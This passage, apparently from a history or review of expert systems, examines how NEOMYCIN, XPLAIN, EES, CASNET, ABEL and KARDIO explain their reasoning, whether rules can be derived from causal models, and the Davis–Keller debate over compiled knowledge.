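Separating control from medical knowledge does not by itself explain the control. One example is CENTAUR, a program for diagnosing lung disease. *A Representation Scheme Using Both Frames and Rules* reports that problems with the rule format in an earlier program, PUFF, led to CENTAUR, which describes each disease's typical features in a structure called a prototype.

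In Centaur, Janice Aikins separated the steps that control a consultation from the inferences about disease. One control step is to determine the subtype of obstructive airways disease after confirming that the patient has it. Clancey says this separation improved the program's explanations because the instruction is no longer implicit in the clauses of a medical rule.

But CENTAUR does not explicitly represent the reason for the step, which is the policy of working from the general to the particular. The policy is built into the instructions at each level of the disease hierarchy, where Clancey considers it as implicit as it was in PUFF's context clauses. In NEOMYCIN, the policy is written once, in metarules that work for any disease, so a user can see that the same principle is behind many steps.

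MOLGEN, a program that plans genetics experiments, has a similar gap. It first looks for differences, then sketches an abstract plan, and then fills in the details. Its author, Mark Stefik, produced this order by giving the operations numerical priorities. An explanation program could therefore report only that one task had a higher priority than another, the weakness that Davis and Buchanan saw in priority numbers.

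### Using the strategy outside medicine

If NEOMYCIN's diagnostic strategy is separate from its medical knowledge, the strategy should work in another field. Clancey generalised the program into HERACLES, a shell that keeps the strategy but not the medical knowledge. He and Tim Thompson then used HERACLES to build CASTER, which diagnoses faults in iron castings.

If a casting has shrinkage cavities, CASTER reasons backward to possible causes, such as a broken mould or a shortage of feed metal. It then traces each cause to a stage of manufacture, such as designing the pattern or melting the metal. CASTER's taxonomy follows those stages, while NEOMYCIN's broad categories describe what can go wrong in the body.

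CASTER supports the claim that the strategy is not specific to medicine, though people building systems with HERACLES could change the metarules and add relations. Clancey called HERACLES an evolving idea rather than a finished tool. In 1993 he wrote that he should have called strategic knowledge "domain-general" instead of "domain-independent". The wording matters because a general procedure still needs a suitable set of relations in each field.

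### Where the reasons run out

Some of the ordering in NEOMYCIN is also unjustified. To test a hypothesis, the program can look for the enabling step, a trigger finding or the most likely symptom. Clancey acknowledged that the order of the metarules for these choices was arbitrary, because his team had no theory of which kind of evidence should come first. The program also considers alternatives at the same level of the taxonomy before it moves down to subtypes, again for no stated reason. A user who asks about either ordering can see what the program did but not why.

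Making the strategy explicit also caused practical problems. Clancey and Conrad Bock rewrote the metarules' premises and the interpreter in a logic language so that other programs could reason about them. The new interpreter made the program about ten times slower and was too obscure to maintain, so they went back to the original one. They kept the logical form of the premises and compiled it into LISP. Compiling the premises did not lose the explanation, because the readable version remained available.

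Another difficulty is deciding when to follow a strategy. Asking the general question first does not always save time. In the boy's case, a "no" to question 8 would have ruled out immunosuppression and leukaemia together, but the answer was yes, so the program had to ask question 9 as well. Clancey's 1993 warning about replacing advice with conditions applies here, since the program would then need more data and might become less robust.

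The strategy came largely from one teacher, Beckett. Clancey's team found that Beckett's best student clearly followed the procedure he taught, which shows that a person can learn it, but not that most students would benefit. Clancey and Letsinger also said they did not yet understand how urgency, cost and human values enter into diagnosis.

### How well it worked

The published evaluation of NEOMYCIN is limited. Clancey and Letsinger reported that preliminary runs gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions, but they did not say how many cases they ran. *Additional Knowledge Structures* reports that MYCIN usually asked 20 to 70 questions. The 12 questions in the boy's case can't be fairly compared with that range because the trace stops before the laboratory tests. Neither Clancey and Letsinger's paper nor Clancey's 1986 review reports a blinded comparison with specialists, like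 the one that tested MYCIN, or a test of whether NEOMYCIN's explanations helped students learn.

Because NEOMYCIN's strategy was explicit, a program called ODYSSEUS could use it to try to work out why a student might have asked a question, which GUIDON could not do. In one example, a question about seizures could have concerned several diseases, but together with the student's other questions it was consistent with checking for meningitis. A question about fever still had three consistent explanations. In 1986, Clancey's team was testing ODYSSEUS on simulated students, which it created by altering NEOMYCIN's knowledge, so the results could not show how well the program would interpret real students' questions.

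Support knowledge remained the largest gap. Clancey and Letsinger's design had included justifications for the medical rules, but Clancey chose to concentrate on strategy and structure, partly to avoid what he called the "bottomless pit" of support explanations. NEOMYCIN can show that it is asking about a compromised host to investigate unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, but it cannot explain how steroids weaken the body's defences.

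## Recording how each rule was derived

Clancey postponed the support for NEOMYCIN's rules, but Swartout made support the main purpose of XPLAIN, which he built as a doctoral student at MIT. The builder of an advisory program gives XPLAIN the medical facts and general methods that a programmer would have in mind. XPLAIN writes the program from them and records each step, rather than attaching reasons to finished rules. When a physician asks why the program requests a calcium level, XPLAIN answers from that record.

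### What users asked

In the 1979 trials of the old Digitalis Advisor, Swartout taped the users' questions and his own answers, and he found three main types of question in the transcripts.

| Type of question | Example | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How did the program calculate its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, which was lower than the user expected? | A description of the program's steps |
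| Justification | Why does it recommend a temporary reduction? | The medical knowledge behind the steps |
| Meaning | Does "stable" kidney function include function that is abnormal but not changing? | A way to compare the user's understanding of a term with the program's |

A trace explanation can answer only questions about method. It cannot explain what "stable" means, for example, because it can only repeat the word. Swartout designed XPLAIN to answer questions about method and justification, but not meaning. He did not report how often each type came up, so the trials don't establish which matters most to users.

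### Facts, methods and a program writer

The builder enters the facts and the methods separately. The facts form the domain model, a network of causes and effects. The part that concerns the heart's rhythm includes these links:

- A higher level of digitalis increases the heart's automaticity.
- Low potassium, high calcium and damage to the heart muscle each increase automaticity too.
- Increased automaticity may lead to ventricular fibrillation, which the model marks as dangerous.

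The model contains facts, such as the link between digitalis and fibrillation, but not what a physician should do about them. That knowledge is in the domain principles, which are general methods for tasks such as prescribing a drug. Swartout compared the division to medical school, where students spend two years learning facts in class and two more watching experienced physicians at work.

A domain principle has a goal, a rationale and a method. The one for anticipating drug toxicity amounts to this:

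- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Rationale:** find anything that causes a dangerous change which a higher level of the drug also causes.
- **Method:** if the patient has that finding, reduce the dose of the drug. Otherwise, maintain the dose.

The principle does not mention digitalis, calcium or potassium. "Drug", "finding" and "dangerous change" are variables, and the domain model supplies their values.

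The third part, the program writer, starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into more specific goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication. For each goal, it uses the most specific principle whose goal matches. For example, a general principle for obtaining a value has the advisor ask "What is the value of x?", while a more specific one for yes-or-no facts has it ask "Is x present?"

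The writer stores each new goal below the goal it came from, along with the principle and facts used to derive it. This produces a refinement tree with "administer digitalis" at the top and the advisor's basic operations at the bottom. The writer produces the advisor once, before any physician uses it (Swartout, 1981, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*), so the tree records why the advisor contains a step. A separate trace records what the step did for a particular patient.

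### Two rules from one principle

The rules about calcium and potassium both come from the principle for anticipating drug toxicity. The writer derives them as follows:

1. It reaches the goal "anticipate digitalis toxicity", which matches the principle's goal if the drug is digitalis.
2. It searches the domain model for findings that fit the rationale. High calcium fits, because it increases automaticity and so can lead to ventricular fibrillation, as digitalis can. Low potassium fits for the same reason.
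3. It tests each match. The finding must not be the high level of digitalis itself, which would otherwise fit the rationale perfectly. The writer also uses each finding only once, even if it leads to several dangers.
4. It checks that the effects add up. The danger from the finding and the drug together must be at least as great as the sum of their separate effects.
5. It copies the method once for each finding and fills in the variables. The first copy reduces the dose of digitalis if calcium is high, and the second reduces it if potassium is low.

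The test in step 4 is necessary because two causes of the same danger do not always combine to make it worse. If digitalis added nothing to a danger that high calcium had already created, a lower dose would not make the patient safer, and the rationale would not support the rule. The writer gets this information from the domain model, where the builder has recorded how causes of the same state combine, rather than working it out from physiology.

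The two rules do not yet cover a patient who has both high calcium and low potassium. The advisor could reduce the dose once if either finding is present, or once for each. The writer treats this choice as another goal and looks for a principle that achieves it. The principle it finds puts the checks in sequence, so that the dose left by the first check becomes the starting dose for the second. The writer may use this principle only under three conditions:

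- No finding causes another. Otherwise the advisor would reduce the dose twice for a single underlying problem.
- The effects of the findings add up, so that having two is worse than having one.
- Each reduction multiplies the dose by a number below 1. Repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

The last condition matters because, with a dose of 0.25 and three findings, subtracting 0.1 for each would leave -0.05, whereas multiplying by 0.8 for each would leave about 0.13. The condition also means that the writer must pick a multiplying method when it later works out how to "reduce the dose".

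A MYCIN rule author could put one clause before another without recording why. XPLAIN records the order of checks as a decision in the tree, along with the principle behind it. Swartout also distinguished his domain principles, which determine what the program will contain, from Davis's metarules, which could only reorder or drop existing rules.

### The answer to WHY

When the advisor prompts for the potassium level and the physician types "why", XPLAIN gives an answer with this content:

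1. The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity.
2. Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation.
3. More digitalis also increases automaticity.
4. So if potassium is low, the system reduces the dose of digitalis.

The first sentence names the goal above the current step in the tree. The next two translate the principle's rationale, replacing its variables with the matching facts, and the last translates the method. If the physician then asks why the advisor needs the calcium level, the answer leaves out the link to fibrillation, which the physician has just read, and points out the similarity to potassium. Swartout's routines for producing English were not much more sophisticated than the old advisor's, and he attributed the improvement to the refinement tree.

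XPLAIN can also report how it reached a dose. In one of Swartout's examples, the patient has no heart muscle damage or potassium shortage, but the calcium level is 13, above the threshold of 11. The advisor therefore multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. This trace explanation shows how the size of the reduction was determined, while the reason for reducing the dose at all comes from the justification.

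The old advisor's explanations mixed medical steps with record keeping. In XPLAIN, the builder marks a step in a principle as of interest only to programmers, and every rule made from that principle inherits the mark. XPLAIN hides the marked steps from physicians, but a maintainer can turn this filter off.

The physician can also ask about the method as a whole. The old advisor answered with a list of seven steps, such as "I check sensitivity due to calcium", without indicating why it chose those checks or what it would do if one was positive. XPLAIN can instead translate the principle, explaining that it looks for findings that cause a danger digitalis also causes (high calcium, low potassium and heart muscle damage) and reduces the dose for each one present. Swartout thought that a programmer's code usually loses this middle level, between the overall goal and the individual checks.

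### Reusing the model to detect poisoning

XPLAIN also generated the part of the advisor that looks for signs of poisoning in patients already taking digitalis. Swartout consulted cardiologists, who sorted the signs into highly specific, moderately specific and non-specific ones. The advisor scores each group, multiplies the scores by 4, 2 and 1 respectively, and adds the results.

Swartout had to add the signs and their specificity to the domain model and write some new principles, but he did not change the program writer. A single principle covers all three groups, because the degree of specificity is one of its variables.

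How well XPLAIN can justify a question depends on the principle behind it. Suppose the physician asks why the advisor asks about paroxysmal atrial tachycardia with block, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. XPLAIN answers that digitalis may cause this disturbance and that it is a highly specific sign of poisoning. If the physician types "why" again, XPLAIN answers only that assessing the highly specific signs is one step in assessing toxicity. The principle behind that step has no rationale, so XPLAIN can only name the higher goal, as MYCIN did.

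### A mistake in the old program

The old advisor treated myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, as a sensitivity like high calcium, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. When Swartout tried to derive this rule, it failed the requirement that effects add up, because myxedema did not add to the danger as the other sensitivities did. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis, so the drug builds up in the body, but does not make patients more sensitive to it.

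The difference affects treatment. A digitalis level that suits other people is dangerous for a patient who is sensitive to the drug, so the physician should aim for a lower level. A patient who removes the drug slowly can have the usual level but needs less digitalis to maintain it. Swartout concluded that myxedema and advanced age, both of which the old advisor treated as sensitivities, belonged in the part of the program that calculates how fast the body removes the drug.

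The old advisor's explanation of the myxedema check was accurate, but it gave a physician no reason to suspect that the program had miscategorized myxedema. The mistake became apparent because deriving the check required a causal link that the builders could not supply. A person still had to notice the problem and look up the answer. Swartout writes that he occasionally found the original program flawed or inconsistent in this way, but describes only this case in detail.

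He had also not yet built the part of the new advisor that calculates how fast the body removes digitalis, which is where myxedema should be taken into account. The new version no longer treated myxedema wrongly, but it did not yet allow for it in that calculation.

A derivation also makes some changes easier. If researchers discover another condition that increases automaticity, the builder adds it to the domain model and runs the program writer again, which produces the check for that condition and its justification. Swartout suggested keeping the old versions. A physician who had used an advisor with fixed dose reductions might wonder why a newer version, which varies the reduction with the potassium level, had lowered the dose so little. The system could explain the change from a record of the differences, but XPLAIN did not keep one.

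### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, in a project called Explainable Expert Systems (EES). Swartout, Paris and Moore write in *Explanations in knowledge systems* that EES was part of the Strategic Computing Initiative of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. In 1985, Robert Neches, Swartout and Johanna Moore described the project's first prototype, the Program Enhancement Advisor, which recommends improvements to Lisp code.

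One addition was a set of definitions for the terms in the goals. XPLAIN's writer needed a principle whose goal matched the current one. If the EES writer finds no match, it uses the definitions to rewrite the goal as one or more equivalent goals and tries again. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, works through an example in which the user wants code that is easier to maintain:

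1. The writer finds a general plan for improving any characteristic of a program, which is to apply transformations that enhance that characteristic.
2. It has no plan for applying all the transformations that enhance maintainability, so it splits them into local ones, which affect a single expression, and distributed ones, which affect several places in the code.
3. It still has no plan for the local ones. It looks up the definition of a transformation that enhances maintainability and finds that it replaces a construct with one that has a more general use.
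4. It lists the local transformations that fit this definition. One of them replaces `setq` with `setf`.
5. It has a plan for applying a single transformation, so the derivation is complete.

Both commands assign a value, but `setq` works only for a simple variable, while `setf` also works for other storage locations, such as the first element of a pair. A conventional system would contain only the rule "replace `setq` with `setf`". The EES writer records every step above, including how it rewrote each goal.

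The project also had the system record its own explanations so that it could answer follow-up questions. In Paris's sample conversation, the system recommends `setf` and the user asks why. It answers that it is applying transformations that enhance maintainability, and that this is one of them. The user asks why again. MYCIN would move up to the next goal and explain why it was trying to improve maintainability. But most people would be asking about the last statement, and EES takes the question that way. It replies with the definition from step 3 and the difference between the two commands.

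The user then asks what a generalized variable is, and the system defines it. When the user types only "Huh?", the system finds in its record that it has already tried a definition, and gives examples instead. So EES could answer some questions about meaning, which Swartout had left out of XPLAIN.

Paris lists three "demonstration-size" systems: the Program Enhancement Advisor and two prototypes, one built with the Digital Equipment Corporation to diagnose faults in local computer networks and the other built with Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles to assist cardiologists in intensive care. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) add a system for diagnosing faults in a space station. They report reusing many of the strategies for composing explanations across these fields, which suggests that the method was not tied to medicine or Lisp.

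There is much less evidence about whether the explanations helped users. Paris's report describes what the systems could produce but does not describe a trial of whether the explanations helped anyone. Swartout's 1983 paper does not report showing XPLAIN's answers to medical users like those who had questioned the old advisor.

### Where the derivation stops

A derivation shows that a rule follows from the builder's facts and principles, but not that those facts and principles are right. Moore and Paris required explanations to come from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. Paris wrote that this guaranteed the explanations' accuracy, but it guarantees only that they match the program. If a builder put the discredited story about bacteria eating glucose into a domain model, the system could derive a rule from it and offer the story as the justification.

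These systems cannot justify the principles themselves. Swartout called the one about drug toxicity a common-sense notion, and XPLAIN can display it but cannot justify it. A physician might object that a lower dose also gives a failing heart less help, which the principle does not take into account. In the Lisp example, the justification ends in the definition that more general constructs make a program easier to maintain. Paris acknowledged that some readers would disagree, but argued that seeing the rationale helps them understand the recommendation. This is an advantage over a bare rule, but the system cannot offer any further justification to a user who rejects the definition.

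XPLAIN does not derive the numbers either. The domain model has no numerical weights, so where the reasoning needs them, XPLAIN prompts the developer for constants while writing the program. The old advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 when calcium was above 10, and the new one multiplied it by 0.8 when calcium was above 11. A patient with a calcium level of 13 and a starting dose of 0.25 would get about 0.19 from the old program and 0.20 from the new one. The causal model does not explain the difference.

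XPLAIN also could not explain the tests that its writer had applied. Swartout had treated them as technical details, but he conceded that whether two effects add up is a medical question that physicians might well ask. The system contained the answer, but Swartout had not written routines to present it.

XPLAIN also could not indicate how much a recommendation mattered. Suppose that at 11 p.m. the advisor recommends waiting three hours before the next dose, which would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours make little difference, and a physician would probably give the drug earlier. A derivation of the dose would not show that the timing was flexible.

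### Whether explaining is as hard as programming

The main practical objection is that deriving rules takes much more work than writing them. A programmer can write "if calcium is above 10, multiply the dose by 0.75" in a minute. To derive a similar rule, the builder has to formalize the causes, how they combine, the general method, and the conditions for using it. Swartout reported that working out how to represent the principles and the model took major effort, yet XPLAIN wrote only part of the advisor. It covered three sensitivities, and Swartout had yet to add the routines for judging whether the patient was improving and adjusting the dose accordingly. The builder could write such parts by hand, but XPLAIN could then explain them only by translating the code.

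Swartout at first planned to write the records of the program's development by hand, because he expected automatic programming to be too hard. He changed his mind during the project. He argued that a system needs the facts and methods a program is based on to explain it with understanding, and that once the system has those, writing the program is not much harder. If he was right, producing such explanations is nearly as hard as automatic programming.

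The same argument applies to recovering the reasons from an existing program. A system that analysed the old advisor's code would need a domain model and principles about as extensive as XPLAIN's, and would then have to infer which of them the programmer had used. This can be ambiguous. In the myxedema check, for example, the reduction of the dose to 0.67 could reflect either greater sensitivity to the drug or slower removal of it, and the arithmetic doesn't show which reason is correct.

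The digitalis work supports Swartout's argument only for a small program. He deliberately left out several hard problems in automatic programming, such as choosing between ways to carry out a step, recovering from a choice that fails, and making the program efficient. In his 1981 paper, he called the argument a conjecture that "still awaits a final resolution".

His reply shows that a builder who has already done the formalizing gains little by writing the program by hand. But it does not reduce the work of formalizing, and a builder who only wants good advice can skip that work, as the builders of MYCIN and the old Digitalis Advisor did.

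Digitalis also suited XPLAIN because physicians could trace the danger through a few causal steps. If a rule rested on an empirical association alone, the builder could only enter the correlation as a fact, and the user would learn little more from the derivation than from the rule.

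## Deriving rules from a causal model

XPLAIN uses its domain model once, while writing the advisor. Other researchers built causal models detailed enough for a program to trace a fault to its consequences. A diagnostic program can reason from such a model each time it diagnoses a case, or the builders can run the model in advance on each possible fault, collect the symptoms it predicts, and turn the results into rules. The model can then help justify the rules if the builders keep it.

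### Diseases as chains of causes

CASNET, a program for diagnosing and treating glaucoma, was an early attempt to reason from causes. *Representation of Expert Knowledge for Consultation* (Kulikowski and Weiss, 1982) explains that the program links findings, such as a pressure reading, to internal states, such as raised pressure in the eye. Causal links, weighted by strength, connect these states. For example, raised pressure usually causes cupping, a hollowing of the optic disc at the back of the eye. CASNET defines a disease as a path through these states, so a diagnosis gives the sequence of causes as well as the name of the disease.

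At a 1976 conference, ophthalmologists tried CASNET on cases of their own choosing, and 44 of them rated its clinical proficiency. 77% called it expert or very competent, and two (5%) called it inadequate. Those two had entered cases in which another disease was a significant part of the problem, and the model covered only glaucoma. The raters had chosen to try the program, so they may not have been typical.

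Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1981), in *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, objected that CASNET still reasoned mainly by passing probability weights from one state to the next. Their own program, ABEL, diagnosed disturbances in the body's salts and acidity. It described a patient's illness at five levels of detail, which the paper simplifies to three in its example of how diarrhoea leads to dehydration:

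1. At the clinical level, diarrhoea causes dehydration.
2. At the intermediate level, diarrhoea causes a loss of fluid from the lower gut, which causes dehydration.
3. At the physiological level, the lost fluid consists of water, sodium and other salts. Losing water when the body is also short of sodium reduces the volume of fluid outside the cells.

The physiological level also explains effects that look contradictory. Fluid from the lower gut contains more potassium than blood plasma does (about 30 to 40 units, against 4 or 5) but less chloride (60 to 90 units, against 100 to 110). Diarrhoea removes this fluid from the body, so it lowers the concentration of potassium in the blood and raises that of chloride. Two associational rules could state both effects, but a reader would not learn from them why the effects go in opposite directions.

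ABEL could also divide an effect among several causes. Suppose a patient has diarrhoea and a severe shortage of potassium, and nobody has mentioned that the patient is also vomiting. ABEL calculates how much of the shortage the diarrhoea can explain and treats the rest as unexplained, which is a reason to look for another cause. PIP, an earlier program, would have attributed the whole shortage to the diarrhoea, so the shortage would not have counted as evidence of vomiting.

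ABEL could describe the same patient in English at each level, so a physician could choose a short or detailed account. But Patil and colleagues had only partly completed the program. In their paper, they worked through one patient and did not test how often ABEL was right.

### A heart that a program can run

The builders of KARDIO, a program for diagnosing heart rhythm disorders (arrhythmias), used a causal model to produce rules. Arrhythmias change the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. KARDIO takes a description of an ECG in words and finds every arrhythmia that could have caused that ECG.

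Patients can have several disorders at once, and the medical literature did not systematically describe the ECGs that complicated combinations produce. The builders found no simple way to predict the ECG of a combination from the ECGs of the individual disorders. They could not copy the rules from textbooks, so they modelled the heart's electrical system.

The model has four types of component. Generators produce electrical impulses, conductors pass them on, summators merge them, and projectors translate them into features of the ECG. Five generators and two conductors can each be normal or in one of several abnormal states. The model represents an arrhythmia as a list of these seven states and outputs a list of ten ECG features. It is qualitative, using values such as "shortened" or "between 100 and 250" instead of exact measurements.

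Igor Mozetič's *Diagnostic Efficiency of Deep and Surface Knowledge in KARDIO* (1990) describes a Prolog version of the model that covers 943 arrhythmias, formed from 29 single disorders. The main Prolog clause states that a heart in a given condition produces a given ECG if its generators, conductors and other components are related in a certain way. So the causal model is itself made of if-then statements, but it differs from MYCIN's rules because its statements describe the parts of a heart.

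The program took 0.063 seconds on average to work out the ECG for a known arrhythmia. Diagnosis requires working backward from the ECG to the arrhythmia, which is much harder. Where two impulses merge, many pairs could have produced the same result, and the program may do much more work before it can rule a pair out. Running the model backward took 66 seconds per ECG. Simulating all 943 arrhythmias and keeping the ones that matched was faster, at about 50 seconds.

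### Two ways to make the model faster

Mozetič first tried diagnosing with simplified models of the heart. The simplest of four levels has one generator, which can be slow, normal or fast. If the ECG shows a rate above 100, the program concludes that the heart is fast, and then considers only the more detailed arrhythmias that fit this description. In one example, it found junctional tachycardia as a possible diagnosis at the third level, then rejected it because none of its detailed forms could produce the ECG.

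The other method was to convert the model into rules:

1. The program simulates every arrhythmia and stores each one with the ECGs it can produce. The resulting table has 5,240 entries, because some arrhythmias can produce several patterns.
2. It makes ten sets of examples from the table, one for each ECG feature.
3. For each value of a feature, a learning program looks for a short description of the arrhythmias that produce this value, just detailed enough to separate them from the others.

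One of the rules concerns the QRS complex, the part of the ECG that shows the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) being activated. In plain English it runs:

If the QRS complex is normal, then the connection between the upper and lower chambers does not show WPW syndrome, the bundle branches (which carry impulses to the ventricles) conduct normally, and the regular ventricular focus (a possible source of impulses in the ventricles) is quiet.

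To diagnose a patient, the program finds the arrhythmias that satisfy the rules for all ten features. Suppose the PR interval, the time between the activity of the upper and lower chambers, is shortened. The rule for this feature allows three conditions of the connection between the chambers: WPW syndrome, LGL syndrome, or normal conduction if certain other parts of the heart are quiet. If the QRS complex is normal, the rule above eliminates WPW syndrome.

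In Mozetič's full example, two diagnoses remain, and the program reports both. They differ only in whether the patient has LGL syndrome. Mozetič points out that the diagnosis with LGL syndrome is potentially more dangerous and might need different treatment.

He compared the four forms of the knowledge on all 3,096 ECG patterns that the model can produce:

| Form of the knowledge | Size (Kb) | Average time to find all diagnoses (seconds) |
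|---|---|---|
| Model at one level of detail | 15 | 50.35 |
| Model at four levels of detail | 45 | 2.67 |
| Table of arrhythmias and ECGs | 750 | 0.22 |
| Rules | 25 | 0.55 |

The rules were about 90 times faster than the one-level model and took up a thirtieth of the table's space. The learning step took 40 hours of processor time, but the builders only had to run it once. Computers are so much faster now than in 1990 that the 50 seconds would hardly matter. The saving would still be important for a system with far more components, because the number of possible faults and combinations of faults grows quickly with the number of components.

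The comparison measures speed and size, not accuracy with patients. The ECG patterns, the table and the rules all came from the model. If the model is wrong about an arrhythmia, all four forms can contain the same mistake, and this test would not detect it.

### What the derived rules leave out

Mozetič found that some of the rules were simple and had a clear medical meaning, but that many were "too complex to be easy to understand". The rule for a shortened PR interval has two alternatives:

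- There is WPW or LGL syndrome, and no atrial flutter or fibrillation.
- Conduction between the chambers is normal, the heart's usual pacemaker and the regular ventricular focus are quiet, and the atrial focus (a possible source of impulses in the upper chambers) is either quiet, in tachycardia, or producing extra beats.

The interval can be short even when conduction is normal, because an impulse that starts outside the usual pacemaker can have a shorter distance to travel. A cardiologist would know this, but the rule does not mention distance. The learning program selected whatever conditions separated a shortened interval from other values, whether or not they would help a reader understand the cause.

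The rules also need a final check because the learning program generalised the descriptions, so the rules can allow combinations of heart states that are physiologically impossible or of no medical interest. KARDIO removes these with a separate part of the model. Someone who read the rules without this check could mistake an impossible combination for a valid diagnosis.

The model can supply some of the missing justification. A user who doubts that a normal QRS complex excludes WPW syndrome can simulate a heart with the syndrome and follow the impulse through each component to the ECG. But the model treats the syndrome as one of seven states of a conductor and specifies which impulse comes out in each state. It has no component for the extra pathway that, in a real patient, lets the impulse reach part of the ventricles early, so it cannot explain why the conductor behaves as it does.

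Unlike XPLAIN, KARDIO also has no record of the reasoning behind each rule. A learning program produced its rules from thousands of table entries. A maintainer can check that no entry contradicts a rule, but this shows only that the rule agrees with the model.

A particular diagnosis is easier to justify. Once the rules have found an arrhythmia, the model can simulate it in about 0.06 seconds and show how it produces the patient's ECG. A system that kept both the rules and the model could find and explain a diagnosis in well under a second, and the model would take up only 15 Kb. Mozetič did not test this combination, but he noted that reasoning from a model allows better explanations than rules do, at whatever level of detail the user wants.

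### Whether diagnosis needs the model

If the rules contain everything that matters for diagnosis, a program does not need to consult the causal model during a case. Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1982) argued in *Deep Versus Compiled Knowledge Approaches to Diagnostic Problem-Solving* that a well-designed diagnostic structure can solve all the problems in its scope efficiently, generally without access to the underlying knowledge.

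One example is MDX, a medical program organised as a hierarchy of diseases. Chandrasekaran's *Towards a Taxonomy Of Problem Solving Types* describes how each disease has its own small group of rules. One of them adds evidence for cholestasis, a blockage in the flow of bile, if the patient has a high level of a liver enzyme called SGOT. The program considers particular liver diseases only after it establishes that the patient has a liver disease. If it rules out liver disease, it skips everything below that in the hierarchy.

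*What is a deep expert system?* (Keravnou and Washbrook, 1989) gives the clearest account of what this argument implies for explanation. On their reading, Chandrasekaran and Mittal distinguish compiled knowledge, which someone has derived from a deeper model, from shallow knowledge, which is a rule of thumb that happens to work. The same rule can be either kind. If a builder derived the SGOT rule from an account of how the liver works, the system can reproduce the derivation as a justification, but it has no derivation to reproduce if a physician simply noticed the association. So Chandrasekaran and Mittal gave the model a role in explaining a diagnosis even though they thought it unnecessary for reaching one.

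KARDIO supports their argument for problems whose cases a builder can list completely. Its rules, together with the final check, can identify all the arrhythmias in the table without running the simulation. Mozetič adds that rules and tables are not equivalent in general, and that generating every pair of disorder and symptoms might not be feasible in many practical applications.

The phrase "in its scope" is therefore important. The wind-borne outbreak of *Coccidioides*, for instance, was outside the scope of any rule that required travel to the San Joaquin Valley. Chandrasekaran, Sticklen and Smith (1987), in *Structure of Medical Knowledge and Deep Reasoning*, accepted that a program needs causal models when some of its diagnostic knowledge is missing. For example, it may have two candidate diagnoses and no rule about which test would separate them. It can assume each diagnosis in turn,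 use the model to predict what would follow, and choose a test for which the predictions differ.

Chandrasekaran's group also built a compiler that took a description of how a household buzzer works and generated a program for diagnosing its faults, according to Chandrasekaran's *Distributed Knowledge Base Systems for Diagnosis and Information Retrieval* (1983). A buzzer is a much easier case than a liver because people designed it and know what every part is for.

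### Davis's objections and Keller's reply

Randall Davis, who had written MYCIN's explanation commands, later wrote programs that found faults in electronic circuits by reasoning directly from a model of a circuit's structure and behaviour. In 1989 he argued that research on compiling such models into rules was "misguided", and Keller answered him point by point a year later.

Davis held that a program's speed depends mainly on how much detail its model contains, not on whether the model is written as rules. He therefore wanted researchers to produce simpler models. Keller agreed that simpler models were important, but argued that the form of the knowledge and the program that interprets it also affect speed. The KARDIO figures give both some support. Adding simpler levels made the model about 19 times faster, although this version also used some ready-made table entries. Converting the knowledge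 to rules made diagnosis about five times faster again.

Davis also considered it largely futile to work out every diagnosis in advance, except for trivial devices. KARDIO was not trivial, but its seven components had a limited number of states. Even so, an earlier and larger version of the heart model produced a table of more than 140,000 entries. Keller's answer was to compile rules only for common problems and return to the model for the others. This requires a way to recognise which problems the rules cover, and he acknowledged that how to describe the right class of problems in advance was still an open question.

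Another objection, from Davis, was that a program needs the model anyway to calculate what each measurement should be in a working device. Keller replied that expected values can come from other sources. If engineers designed a component to operate between 20 and 40°C, a program can tell that a reading of 106°C is abnormal without a simulation. Davis's objection is stronger for the digital circuits he studied, where the correct value at one point depends on the current inputs. KARDIO avoids the problem because its rules work directly from the features of the ECG.

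Davis also warned that compiled knowledge has assumptions built into it. Keller accepted this, and argued that the assumptions make it fast. His example was a device with six components. A technician following a complete decision tree makes three measurements on average to find the faulty component. If the builder assumes that components 5 and 6 never fail, the average falls to 2.25, and if component 2 never fails either, it falls to 1.66. But if component 5 does fail, the shortened tree can only lead the technician to a working component.

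An explanation that traces the steps through the shortened tree would be accurate but would omit the assumption. To warn the technician, the system would have to store the assumption with the tree and check it against the case.

Finally, Davis objected that rules and decision trees hide how a device works. Keller agreed that the model is more transparent, but thought this did not matter, because nobody should need to read compiled rules any more than programmers need to read the machine code a compiler produces. The derivation remains available, and the system can return to the model.

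This is a good answer if the system keeps the model and can show users the relevant part of it. It fails if a maintainer corrects a rule by hand without changing the model, since the model no longer justifies the rule that the system uses. Programmers face the same problem if they alter machine code directly, and usually avoid it by changing the source code and compiling again. Maintainers of derived rules would likewise need to change the model and derive the rules again.

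Keller offered little evidence that compilation works well in practice, and said that very few experiments had tested either side's claims. He cited work by Steven Minton on PRODIGY, a program that learns rules for solving problems. Simplifying the rules made PRODIGY more than 50% faster, but letting it learn new rules indiscriminately slowed it down.

### Where causal models stop

Even a detailed model leaves some links unexplained. Patil and colleagues wrote that ABEL's causal links "represent strong associations, not logical truth", and that a conclusion becomes less reliable with every link in the chain. If five independent links each hold in 90% of cases, the whole chain holds in about 59%. A longer explanation may therefore be more informative but less likely to be true. This is one reason ABEL also reasoned at levels where a single link covers several steps.

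CASNET's weights serve a similar purpose to MYCIN's certainty factors. A link from raised pressure to cupping is more informative than a rule that goes straight from a pressure reading to glaucoma, but a user can't learn from the link's weight why cupping follows only "usually".

The medical subjects also suited causal modelling. Kulikowski and Weiss chose glaucoma partly because fairly satisfactory causal models could explain most of what physicians observed, and because it mostly affects a single organ. They noted that medicine generally had few systematic links between patterns of findings and the internal states behind them. The chemistry of the acid and salt disturbances that ABEL covered was well understood, but many of the diseases that lead to them were not.

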